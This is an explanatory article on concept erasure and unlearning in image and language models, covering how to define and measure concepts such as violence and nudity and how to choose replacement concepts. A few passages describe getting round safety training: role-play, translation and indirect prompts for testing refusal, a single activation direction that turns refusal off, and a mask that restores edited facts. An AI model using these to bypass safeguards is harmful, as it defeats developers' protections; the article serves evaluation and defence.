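# Defining abstract concepts so that they can be erased from or edited in generative models

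## What it means to edit a concept in a generative model

Concept erasure is the practice of changing a trained generative model, or the way it runs, so that it no longer produces or uses a chosen idea. Generative models learn to write text or make images from enormous collections of material, much of it scraped from the web with little curation. Developers often want to remove some of what a model has learned, such as nudity, a painter's style, a copyrighted character, or knowledge useful for building weapons. Retraining from scratch without that material usually costs too much, so since about 2023 researchers have worked extensively on altering the finished model instead.

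The request "remove violence from this model" does not specify a set of images, sentences or weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for a program to act on. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) counts bloodshed, gunfights and riots among the forms that violence takes in pictures, and shows that earlier methods suppress the bloodshed but not the gunfights or riots. Violent sentences are also hard to specify, since a threat, a war report and a first-aid manual may share much of their vocabulary. Specifying the weights is harder still. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model is not a database, and that nobody has a clean way to find and delete one self-contained piece of information in it.

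In their survey of the field, *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask three questions about a removal request: where the unwanted content may appear, how to judge that it is present, and what must be preserved. A request to "remove violence" doesn't specify any of these, so whoever carries it out must specify them in a form the model can use.

### How an image generator turns a prompt into a picture

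Most of the image generators in the erasure literature are diffusion models, with Stable Diffusion as the usual test case. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to real images in many small steps, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a separate encoder produces. Write $z_t$ for the latent at noise step $t$, $c$ for the text prompt, $\epsilon$ for the true noise and $\epsilon_\theta$ for the network's prediction, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Training then minimises the average squared gap between the two:

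$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Generation reverses this process. The system starts from pure noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it (30 times in the experiments of Cai and colleagues). A decoder then expands the final latent into a picture.

A text encoder, commonly CLIP, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP's training places the embeddings of matching captions and images close together. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers connect the prompt's embeddings to the picture. They compute a query for each region of the picture, and a key and a value for each word. Each region then receives a mixture of the values, weighted by how well the keys match its query. Two weight matrices compute the keys and values from the text embeddings, and some erasure methods edit little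 besides these matrices.

One more piece of arithmetic matters for erasure. To make the picture follow the prompt closely, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and the system combines them by a rule called classifier-free guidance:

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

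Here $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ are the network's predictions with and without the prompt. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes, and $\alpha$ scales it. At $\alpha = 0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha = 1$ the result is the ordinary prompted prediction, and a typical setting of 7.5 heavily exaggerates the prompt's effect. If some component of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value at that setting is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. An erasure method can instead compute the difference that the word "violence" makes and subtract a multiple of it. This pushes the picture away from whatever the network associates with that word, which may be much less than the developer meant by it.

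### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and turns the last token's final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The system converts these scores into probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

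Nearly all current models are transformers, whose layers add to a running vector where one might expect them to replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part mainly moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately, and much of the factual recall seems to happen there. The vectors $h$ are activations, which differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

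That difference between weights and activations shows up inside the MLP, whose output is a weighted sum. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, put it this way:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i} a_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a row of a weight matrix and is the same for every input. Each $a_i$ is a number that the model computes from the input $\mathbf{x}$, and it sets how much of that row enters the sum. A single row often contributes to several unrelated concepts, and a single concept often spreads over many rows. Researchers call rows that contribute to several concepts polysemantic. A leading explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that models encode more features than their vectors have dimensions, so features must share space, although Barez and colleagues stress that for large language models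 this remains a hypothesis. Whatever the cause, blanking a row to erase the concept of guns damages other concepts and leaves the parts of the gun concept that are stored in other rows. Methods such as PISCES, from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, therefore first split the rows into finer components.

### What each remedy changes

A developer responding to the request about violence can choose from several remedies, most of which researchers now call "unlearning". *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts them by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only suppress it. Removal methods typically change the weights, while suppression methods can act on the input, the activations, the output scores or also the weights.

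In output filtering, a second program, often a classifier, inspects what the model produces and blocks some of it, without changing the model. System prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and filters on the user's prompt also leave the weights unchanged. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter can only detect Spiderman if it has learned what Spiderman looks like, so the system as a whole still contains the concept even where the model does not.

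Refusal training changes a model's weights to teach it a behaviour, which is to decline certain requests. Whether a reply counts as a failure therefore depends on the request as well as the reply. Feng and colleagues recommend that testers try role-play, translation and indirect instructions before concluding that the behaviour has changed. Barez and colleagues report that researchers have found a single direction in a model's activations that steers it towards or away from refusing. If such a simple adjustment can turn refusal off, the model probably still has the knowledge it was refusing to share.

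Unlearning in its original sense concerns data. The developer divides the training data $\mathcal{D}_0$ into a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$, whose influence should go, and a retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$, which should keep its influence. Ideally the result is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained on the retain set alone. With $\mathcal{A}$ for the training algorithm, $\mathcal{U}$ for the unlearning procedure and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the survey by Feng and colleagues states the condition as

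$$\mathrm{Dis}\big(\Pr(\mathcal{U}(\theta_0, \mathcal{D}_0, \mathcal{D}_f)) \,\Vert\, \Pr(\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D}_r))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $\mathrm{Dis}$ measures the distance between two distributions over weights and $\epsilon$ is here a small tolerance. This is admirably exact, and there is no concept anywhere in it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which the character happened to appear. It can generate Mickey Mouse all the same. One could enlarge the forget set, but the same authors observe where that leads with Spiderman: out go comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form.

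Knowledge editing is narrower. It treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, and makes a small change to the weights so that the model gives a different object. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that removing uranium this way would require listing and editing every relation for which the model holds information about uranium. The edits may also be shallow. *One Mask to Rule Them All*, a 2026 study of edited models, used a small number of edits to train a sparse mask on the weights. The mask restored the original answers for facts outside its training set, which showed that the edits had suppressed the old facts without removing them.

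Concept erasure targets an idea and can be done through further training, direct recalculation of some weights, or guidance while the model runs. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) distinguish it from unlearning because it suppresses a meaning and does not try to undo the influence of particular training examples. This distinction is hard to maintain because many methods called "concept unlearning" train on a forget set and a retain set, both chosen to represent a concept.

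A method's label is therefore poor evidence of how much it removes. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, distinguish between erased models that steer away from a concept and those that have lost the ability to make it. Both can produce the same harmless picture when asked for a dog. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026), an audit of erased image models, found that further training removed the most, direct recalculation of weights removed less, and guidance at run time left the concept in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives a comparable split mathematically for language models. The output depends on the decoder, which turns vectors into tokens, but what the internal vectors encode depends on the earlier layers, so they may still encode a concept that is missing from the output. *Pristine Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem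 by training an image model to keep unsafe knowledge in a detachable branch, though someone must still decide, before training starts, which knowledge is unsafe.

### A working definition of a concept, and its gaps

Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose examples of concepts are Harry Potter, Sunday and guns, say that defining "concept" precisely is "nontrivial" and adopt a working definition. They define a concept as a group of features, examples or words that share a property, that people can understand, and that can be located inside the model. The idea comes from research on individual neurons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) "loosely" defined a concept as a group of words that cohere with respect to a linguistic property, a definition better suited to studying language than to handling a request to edit or erase the concept of guns.

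The definition works well enough for Harry Potter, because a name and a fixed cast of characters mark out the group. It does not settle whether the concept of guns includes water pistols, nail guns or a country's firearms law. Any collection of things has some property in common, and the definition gives no rule for choosing which property matters. Features, examples and words are also different kinds of thing, so a list of words will miss a picture of a shooting with an innocent caption, and a folder of such pictures will not cover a written account of a shooting.

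Requiring that a concept be locatable inside the model creates a different problem, because it makes the concept depend on the search. If a researcher looks for violence in the activations and finds nothing, the model may lack the concept, the method may have missed it, or violence may never have been a concept in the required sense. Even when a search succeeds, it may not find everything. Barez and colleagues caution that finding a direction that controls refusal does not show that this direction is the only or the whole representation of refusal. An editor who defines the concept as whatever the search found, and deletes that, will count the erasure as complete even if other representations of the concept remain.

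*Understanding AI from the Inside* drops the requirement that humans understand a concept, and defines one as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. This may well be the better account of what networks contain, but it gives little help to an editor who starts from an English word. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats a concept as a relation between a symbol and a set of concrete examples, so that "red" and the Latin "rubrum" express the same concept when they go with the same objects. This definition helps an editor see that a request supplies only the symbol and that someone still has to produce the set of examples.

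Sets of this kind rarely have clear boundaries. In their survey, Feng and colleagues therefore represent the test for presence as a function $h_T(x, y)$, which gives each pair of prompt $x$ and output $y$ a score between 0 and 1. They advise reading the score as a matter of degree when the target is a concept or a style. A picture can then count as half violent, and the developer still has to decide whether that is enough to act on.

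### Abstract, broad and vague

Researchers often attribute failed erasure to the concept being abstract, but they do not always mean the same thing by "abstract". Cai and colleagues base their argument on broad concepts, which take many dissimilar forms, but in their list of contributions they attribute this variety to "abstract concepts". Xie and colleagues give both "church" and "freedom" as examples of abstract or highly entangled categories, although a church, unlike freedom, can be photographed.

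A concept is abstract if nobody can observe it directly and people must recognise it through other signs. In *Beyond concreteness*, a paper on the psychology of language, Bolognesi (2025) distinguishes abstractness from generality. "Animal" is more general than "beagle", but one can see both, while "restorative justice" is less general than "justice" and no easier to see. In *On abstraction*, Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli (2020) measured the two properties separately across more than 13,000 nouns. Justice and banana were at opposite ends of the abstractness scale, and furniture and rocking chair were far apart on the generality scale. (They call the second scale specificity, a word that erasure papers use for how far an edit leaves everything except the erased concept unchanged.) Sunday, from Gur-Arieh's list, is abstract but otherwise easy to define. No photograph shows it as such, but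 it has one name, a stable set of facts and a boundary at midnight, so an editor who wants to erase it can easily list the signs by which to recognise it.

A broad concept needs a forget set that covers its variety. "Animal" includes beagles, penguins and giraffes, all of which can be seen in an image and are clearly animals. A forget set made up only of dogs would leave penguins unerased, and adding other kinds of animals would fix this.

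A term is vague if it has borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry notes that people also use "vague" loosely to mean "very general", and gives "prime number" as an example of a term that is general but not vague, since it covers infinitely many numbers but every whole number either is prime or is not. "Vase" is vague even though vases are visible objects with a familiar shape, because as a vase gets wider and shallower, people reach a point where they cannot say whether it is a vase or a bowl. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that when people are asked whether an elevator is a vehicle, they disagree with one another and are inconsistent in their own answers. It also notes that vagueness can concern which features count, as well as how much of a feature is enough.

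Violence has all three properties. A picture can show a fist and a bruise, but the viewer has to infer the intent that separates an assault from an accident. Violence ranges from riots to domestic threats. It also has borderline cases of both sorts, over how rough a shove must be to count and over whether consent, injury or a comic tone should matter at all. More training examples help with riots, but they can't settle whether a boxing match falls under the request. Someone has to decide that and record the decision before anyone collects a forget set.

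## Writing down what is to be removed

An operational definition of a concept gives a procedure for telling whether the concept is present in a picture or a sentence, stated so that a second person could follow it and get the same result. The idea comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures so high that every known gauge broke down. He therefore had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept means "nothing more than a set of operations".

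The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Operationalism* (2009) explains that philosophers now generally reject operationalism as a theory of meaning, but it is still relevant to comparing erasure results. Bridgman wrote that two sets of operations define two concepts, which strictly should have separate names. He allowed a shared name only for convenience, when both procedures gave the same results in the cases where both applied. Researchers who erase "nudity" from image generators use at least four procedures to detect it. One counts a bare armpit as nudity and another counts only exposed genitalia, yet researchers report the results under the same heading.

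### Four levels from a word to a number

Social scientists have spent decades measuring abstract concepts such as democracy and ideology, which people define in conflicting ways. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluating generative AI raises the same difficulty. They adapt a 2001 framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four parts. The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. The systematized concept is a written definition that covers some of those meanings and connects them to things one can observe. The instrument is the procedure, such as a classifier, a scoring rule or a set of guidelines for annotators, that applies the definition to a case, and the measurements are the results.

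Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as their running example. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To write a definition, a researcher might choose three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and then look for linguistic patterns that demean them, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Wallach and colleagues call these observable patterns indicators. The definition must also say how to combine the indicators, which in this example means adding up their occurrences. No one has to decide who will do the counting, or with what instructions, until the definition is complete.

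Keeping the levels apart helps because either the definition or the instrument that applies it can be faulty while the other is sound. Wallach and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who applied it had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one.

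In erasure, the jump can cause errors at two stages, because the developer uses the concept both to choose what to remove and to judge whether the removal worked. Suppose a developer collects pictures of bloodshed as the forget set for violence, then tests the model with a blood detector. The model will pass even though it still produces pictures of riots.

### Working through "violence"

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Not only Look, but also Listen*, came close to supplying the missing level when they built XD-Violence, a collection of 4,754 videos for training violence detectors. They quoted the World Health Organization, which defines violence as the intentional use of force or power, actual or threatened, that causes or is likely to cause injury, death, psychological harm or deprivation. They then said that nobody had proposed a definition general enough for violent events, and chose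 six classes: abuse, car accidents, explosions, fighting, riots and shootings. Most car accidents are unintentional, so the list conflicts with the WHO definition. They chose these classes because they are clear, common and dangerous, which makes sense for surveillance cameras. But a developer who used the labels to edit an image generator would remove car accidents as well as assaults.

A written definition of violence needs to specify several things that the word leaves open, starting with who or what is harmed. A competition to detect violent film scenes, described in *The MediaEval 2013 Affect Task Violent Scenes Detection* (2013), used the definition "physical violence or accident resulting in human injury or pain". This excludes cruelty to animals and riots in which people break only windows. By contrast, *QVAD* (2026), which presents a system for spotting unusual events in video, includes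 mass property destruction and looting in its criteria for the riot class of the XD-Violence dataset.

The definitions also differ on threats. Aiming a gun without firing it is violence under the World Health Organization's definition but not under MediaEval's, which requires injury or pain. The QVAD criteria include pointing a firearm with intent but exclude an argument without physical contact. They also exclude organised sport unless someone is harmed, so a boxing match counts as violence if a boxer bleeds.

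Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit rules for violence in aftermath, war reporting and cartoons, in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. They publish the full instructions for the vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) that grades each picture as not relevant, safe, partial or full. A body on the ground counts as full violence even if the picture doesn't show the act that caused the death. Drawn and animated violence counts as much as photographed violence. News and historical pictures are not exempt, although the instructions for hate exempt historical and educational pictures that don't endorse the symbol they show.

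Someone also has to choose the visible signs and the rule for combining them. Intent isn't visible, so Kil and colleagues rely on signs such as a knife at a throat or a terrified face with a weapon nearby. Adding up the signs, as in the example of demeaning text, would work badly here. Suppose a faint red splash, a dropped shell casing and moody lighting score 1 point each, and a gun aimed at someone's head scores 3. An atmospheric corridor with all three minor signs would then total 3, the same as an imminent shooting. Kil and colleagues instead grade by the most severe sign, which gives 1 for the corridor and 3 for the shooting.

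Now take two developers with different worries. One runs an illustration service for children and wants to keep gore away from them. This developer adapts the MediaEval wording into an injury definition: a picture is violent if it shows a person with a wound, with blood on the body, or in pain from a blow or an accident. The other runs a service whose users send one another menacing pictures. Borrowing from the World Health Organization, this developer writes an attack definition: a picture is violent if it shows someone using or threatening force against a person who has not agreed to it. In both cases drawings count the same as photographs, and it makes no difference whether the scene comes from the news. The rules for combining the signs are

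$$\text{injury definition:}\quad \text{wound} \lor \text{blood on body} \lor \text{pain}$$

$$\text{attack definition:}\quad (\text{weapon aimed} \lor \text{blow} \lor \text{restraint}) \land \text{visible target} \land \lnot\,\text{consent}$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Applied to five pictures, they give these results:

| Picture | Injury definition | Attack definition |
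|---|---|---|
| A robber aims a gun at an unhurt cashier | Not violent | Violent |
| A driver with a bleeding forehead sits beside a crashed car | Violent | Not violent |
| A boxer with a cut eyebrow takes a punch in a title fight | Violent | Not violent |
| A wounded civilian lies in an empty street after an air raid | Violent | Not violent |
| A cartoon pirate raises an axe over a sailor | Not violent | Violent |

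Both definitions are defensible, but they disagree about every picture. The instrument for the injury definition could be three yes-or-no questions to a vision-language model, one for each sign. The attack definition needs a further question about consent. Consent, like intent, isn't directly visible, so the instrument would have to rely on gloves, a ring and a referee as evidence of it. If an edited model produced these five pictures, the injury instrument would classify three as violent and the attack instrument the other two. A developer who had removed everything that meets the injury definition would still fail a test based on the attack definition, because the robber and the pirate would remain.

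Even a careful definition needs to be tested on real cases. The MediaEval organisers tried to make their definition of violence as objective as possible, but *Benchmarking Violent Scenes Detection in Movies* reports that it led to inconsistencies. In 2013 they added a second definition, which covers scenes that one would not let an eight-year-old see because they contain physical violence. This is closer to what parents want from a film filter, though people disagree about what children should see. *VSD, a public dataset for the detection of violent scenes in movies* notes that such a subjective definition requires several annotators.

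### Choosing what the model should lose

A definition of violence determines which pictures or sentences count as violent. The developer must still decide whether to remove the concept's name, its appearance, the knowledge connected with it, a label that others could read from the activations, or only some of its uses.

Removing the name stops the word "violence" from having its effect in a prompt. A tester can check this with prompts that contain the word, but it is a modest goal. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) collected 4,703 prompts by real users that were likely to produce inappropriate images, a set known as I2P. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic according to an automatic score, yet Stable Diffusion produced inappropriate images from them 39% of the time.

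If the concept's appearance has to be removed, the tester must inspect the pictures, including those from prompts that never name the concept. Kil and colleagues give the example of "a dark exchange in an alley", which can produce a picture of a drug deal without mentioning drugs.

Knowledge matters most in language models. To test whether it has been removed, the tester has to ask for the facts in new wordings and for conclusions that depend on them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", warns that many benchmarks reward a model merely for not disclosing the forgotten material when prompted, and can miss abilities derived from that material. The paper proposes reserving the term for removing the influence of specified training data, and argues that other kinds of forgetting need their own guarantees.

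A developer may instead want to hide a label, such as whether a text describes violence, from anyone who reads the model's activations. The usual check is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations and see whether it predicts the label better than guessing, since the model's output would not show whether the label is hidden.

When only some uses of a concept are to be removed, the model must keep the concept itself. For example, it might explain how to treat a stab wound but decline to plan a stabbing. Testing this requires harmful and harmless requests about the same subject, and a score that covers both. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for language models, supplies such pairs. According to the paper, earlier benchmarks chose what a model should retain by how close its topic was to what was being removed, and none paired requests about the same concept that differed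 in intent.

### The form in which a definition reaches the method

Erasure methods rarely take a page of prose as input, so the developer has to convert the written definition into a word, prompt pairs, images, a forget set, labels or internal features. This conversion changes the definition.

The simplest way to specify what to remove is with a word or list of words. Schramowski and colleagues use a string of 20 terms, including "violence", "blood", "weapons" and "cruelty", and steer each picture away from them. The model's associations with these words therefore become the definition, and some of those associations are biased. They found that Stable Diffusion produced nude images more than 75% of the time for the prompt "japanese body", compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. A developer who enters "nudity" may therefore also be including the model's association between nudity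 and Japanese women. Such a list also can't include the written definition's exceptions, so it doesn't protect a medical illustration.

Pairs of prompts give tighter control. Cai and colleagues take a prompt for an artistic nude of a couple in a dressing room and write a second prompt that puts the couple in casual clothing and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. They generate images from both prompts and treat the difference between the images' CLIP embeddings as the concept. For concepts such as "sexual" they use 400 pairs, with four images for each prompt. The result depends on the substitute chosen. In this pair, "sexual" is defined as the difference between a nude couple and a casually dressed one, which is mostly bare skin. If every pair for violence swapped a weapon for an umbrella, the method would learn to remove weapons but would probably leave fistfights in.

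Example images can show what is hard to put into words, but they also show everything else in the frame. Wu and colleagues collected non-violent videos with the same backgrounds as the violent ones, so that detectors would not learn to identify violence by the scenery. Kil and colleagues sort their examples into families (for violence, these could be blood, brutal actions and weaponry) and give each harmful entry a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body". They acknowledge that the families, examples and counterparts can leave out violations or encode bias.

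For a language model, the concept to be removed is usually specified by a forget set of texts. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which uses Harry Potter as its example, treats passages from the books only as a starting point. Because the concept also appears in other contexts, the paper proposes expanding the set, guided by the neurons and layers most responsible for text about the concept. The books also contain a good deal of ordinary English about trains and school dinners, so the passages include unrelated material.

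Labels reflect the judgement of whoever assigned them. Several erasure papers use Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images. It was trained on pictures that people in the United States rated from 1 ("immoral/blameworthy") to 5 ("moral/praiseworthy"), and its developers treated an average below 2.5 as inappropriate. A developer who uses Q16 to decide what counts as violence is relying on American moral ratings. The training set also contained almost no explicit nudity. Q16 handles such images poorly, so Schramowski and colleagues added a second classifier.

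Internal features are the furthest from anything a person wrote. In *Concept Acupuncturist*, Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They run prompts that contain the concept, find the features most relevant to it, and train the model to behave as if those features were weaker. The concept is therefore defined by the features that responded to the prompts. They edit only the cross-attention block most strongly associated with the concept, though they note that concepts are spread over several blocks. For nudity, strong activations appeared in a block that earlier research had linked to overall composition, so a developer should check that the selected features don't also affect layout.

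### The I2P categories as a definition by list

I2P began with a general definition too. Schramowski and colleagues call content inappropriate if seeing it might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety. They then narrow this to seven categories and describe each with search terms:

| Category | Search terms |
|---|---|
| Hate | hate |
| Harassment | harassment, bullying, mocking, threatening |
| Violence | violence, violence acts, suffering, humiliation |
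| Self-harm | self-harm, suicide, eating disorder, attempts at harming oneself |
| Sexual content | nudity, sexual, sexual acts, content meant to arouse |
| Shocking images | shocking, obscene gestures, bodily fluids, profane subjects |
| Illegal activity | illegal activity, drug use, theft, vandalism |

For each term, they searched Lexica, a website of images that users had made with Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts behind the 250 closest matches. (The paper gives the number of terms as 26 but lists 25.) Matches were ranked by similarity in CLIP's embeddings, so no person judged whether a prompt belonged in its category.

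Anyone can read a list and object to an item. But a list gives no rule for what it doesn't mention, and its categories can be surprising. "Suffering" and "humiliation" are in the violence category, so a prompt for a grieving widow could count towards violence. "Threatening" is under harassment and "bodily fluids" is under shocking images, so a prompt for a man with a raised knife or a pool of blood may not be in the violence category.

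The scoring widens the category further, because Schramowski and colleagues ran the same two classifiers on the images from all seven categories and counted an image if either classifier flagged it. A nude figure from a violence prompt therefore raises the score for violence. They report that 43% of unedited Stable Diffusion's images from the violence prompts contained something inappropriate, though not necessarily violence. They caution that inappropriate content is not limited to the seven categories and varies between cultures.

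### Nudity, sexual content and three kinds of validity

I2P also lists "nudity" under sexual content, alongside "sexual acts". The two concepts overlap but are different. A life-drawing class involves nudity without being sexually explicit, and two people can perform a sexual act with most of their clothes on. Kil and colleagues recognize this difference, describing sexual content as a combination of naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. But they grade sexual prompts using the instructions they wrote for nudity, which consider only how much of the body is exposed, so a fully covered person is rated safe regardless of what that person is doing.

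In measurement theory, content validity is the extent to which a written definition covers the important aspects of the background concept and nothing else, and the instrument follows that definition. An exposure scale for sexual content lacks content validity because it omits sexual acts. An instrument can also include too much. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses NudeNet, a program that detects body parts, and counts nine kinds of exposure as nudity, including feet, armpits and bellies. In *Zero-Residual Concept Erasure via Progressive Alignment in Text-to-Image Model* (2025), 330 of the 1,234 exposed regions produced by the unedited Stable Diffusion model were armpits, so an edit that only covered armpits would have cut the total by more than a quarter.

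Convergent validity means that two instruments for the same concept give similar results. If they don't, one of them is wrong or they measure different things. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video* (2026) compares the XD-Violence labels with the judgement of people who decided whether each clip warranted review. One annotator decided on 97 of 100 clips and agreed with the labels on 97.9% of those, which is reassuring given how odd the dataset's list of categories is. The annotator was unsure about a clip of a dead whale bursting as someone cuts it open, which the dataset classes as an explosion. The paper concludes that "review warranted" is slightly wider than "violent" because it includes threats, but that it leaves out explosions that endanger nobody.

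Scores for "nudity" are harder to compare. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts any exposed body part that NudeNet scores above 0.45, and *Beyond Text Prompts* sets the threshold at 0.6. When two such papers report different scores for two erasure methods, the difference may come from the methods or from the definitions of nudity.

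Discriminant validity is the reverse requirement, that measurements of different concepts should differ. To check it, a tester could score life drawings and clothed sexual scenes for both nudity and sexual explicitness. The drawings should score high for nudity and low for explicitness, and the clothed scenes should do the opposite. If the tester uses a single exposure scale for both concepts, the check is impossible because each picture gets the same score for both. A developer who meant to remove pornography may then remove classical sculpture and, based on the results, count that as a success.

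### The objection that some concepts are too contested

One could object that this approach works for nudity, where people can at least point to a body part, but not for concepts on which they deeply disagree. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2024) contrasts two definitions of hate speech. One covers speech that promotes violence, and the other covers speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing in society. A calm essay arguing that some group should not have the vote would be hate speech only under the second. Choosing a definition therefore means taking a side in a political argument, which engineers may feel they have no business doing.

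There is evidence that written definitions help less with such concepts. Kil and colleagues compared their vision-language model's grades with the majority verdict of human annotators on 328 images. The two matched exactly 84% of the time for sexual content and 75% for violence, but only 57% for hate and 45% for harassment. Part of the gap may come from errors by the model, and the annotators worked from a shortened version of the instructions. But harassment depends on the relations between people, which are hard to show in a still image.

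Abstract concepts are hard to define, but a developer who types "hate" into an erasure method without defining it still ends up with one account of hate. That account comes from the captions in the training data or from the crowdworkers who labelled the examples, and nobody has to defend it. Wallach and colleagues argue that when a measurement has no written definition, people can reach many of the choices behind it only through the instrument, which few outside machine learning are able to examine. A written definition lets people outside the field point out mistakes. In their example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might point out that the researchers forgot to include being called "inspirational".

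Publishing a definition will not end the dispute, and removing what it covers may harm the people it was meant to protect. Wallach and colleagues warn that a system which suppresses demeaning text could also block members of the affected groups who want help writing about their own experiences. When people cannot agree on one definition, a developer can split the concept and remove the parts separately, as with the injury and attack definitions of violence. Each part then has its own name and test, and a critic can accept one removal while objecting to the other.

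## Deciding where the concept ends and what takes its place

A written definition specifies which pictures or sentences count as the concept. Before editing a model, the developer also has to decide which subtypes to remove along with the concept, and which similar concepts, or things that often appear alongside it, to keep. For an image generator, the developer must also decide what should replace the concept, because a prompt that used to produce it will still produce some picture. Once the model can no longer show a robber threatening a cashier, for example, the same prompt might produce an unarmed customer, an empty shop or a landscape. If the developer doesn't choose a replacement, the method's default settings will determine it.

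### What the model should produce instead

Many erasure methods train the model to respond to the erased concept as if the prompt had named something else, the replacement concept. (Papers also call it the anchor or, confusingly, the target.) Write $c_e$ for the erased concept, $c_r$ for the replacement, $\theta$ for the original weights and $\theta'$ for the edited ones. The edit then tries to minimise

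$$\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_r)\rVert^2$$

so that the edited network's noise prediction for "church", say, matches the original network's prediction for the replacement. Researchers have often used a fixed replacement for everything, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether that is a good choice. They took 25 kinds of object in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. In each group they erased one concept, such as the English springer (a breed of spaniel), once with each of seven replacements: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the parent category ("dog"), two unrelated concepts and an empty prompt. The model generated 500 pictures of each kind before and after an edit. The researchers measured the damage as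 the drop in how often a standard image classifier had the right name among its five best guesses.

The synonym damaged other concepts least, but only because it changed so little, and it also erased the least. Among the other replacements, closely related concepts did the least damage in all five groups. For example, replacing "English springer" with "Clumber spaniel" worked well, as did replacing "garbage truck" with "moving van". Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The parent category harmed related concepts, and in three groups it erased slightly less thoroughly than the alternatives.

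Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *SELECT*, ran a similar comparison on ten concepts, including the cat, the Eiffel Tower and Pikachu. They measured how far each edit lowered the model's score for the erased concept and for its neighbours:

| Type of replacement | Example for "cat" | Fall for the erased concept | Fall for its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | kitten | 4.2% | 1.4% |
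| Visually similar | tiger | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Parent or empty prompt | animal | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | raccoon | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | chair | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Replacing a concept with a sibling erased it more thoroughly than replacing it with its parent or an empty prompt, and did slightly less harm to neighbouring concepts. Unrelated replacements erased the most but did about twice as much harm to neighbours. Zhang and colleagues rank siblings first, using a combined score that does not rise with further erasure past a threshold. A developer for whom removing the concept matters far more than protecting its neighbours could use the same table to justify an unrelated replacement such as "chair".

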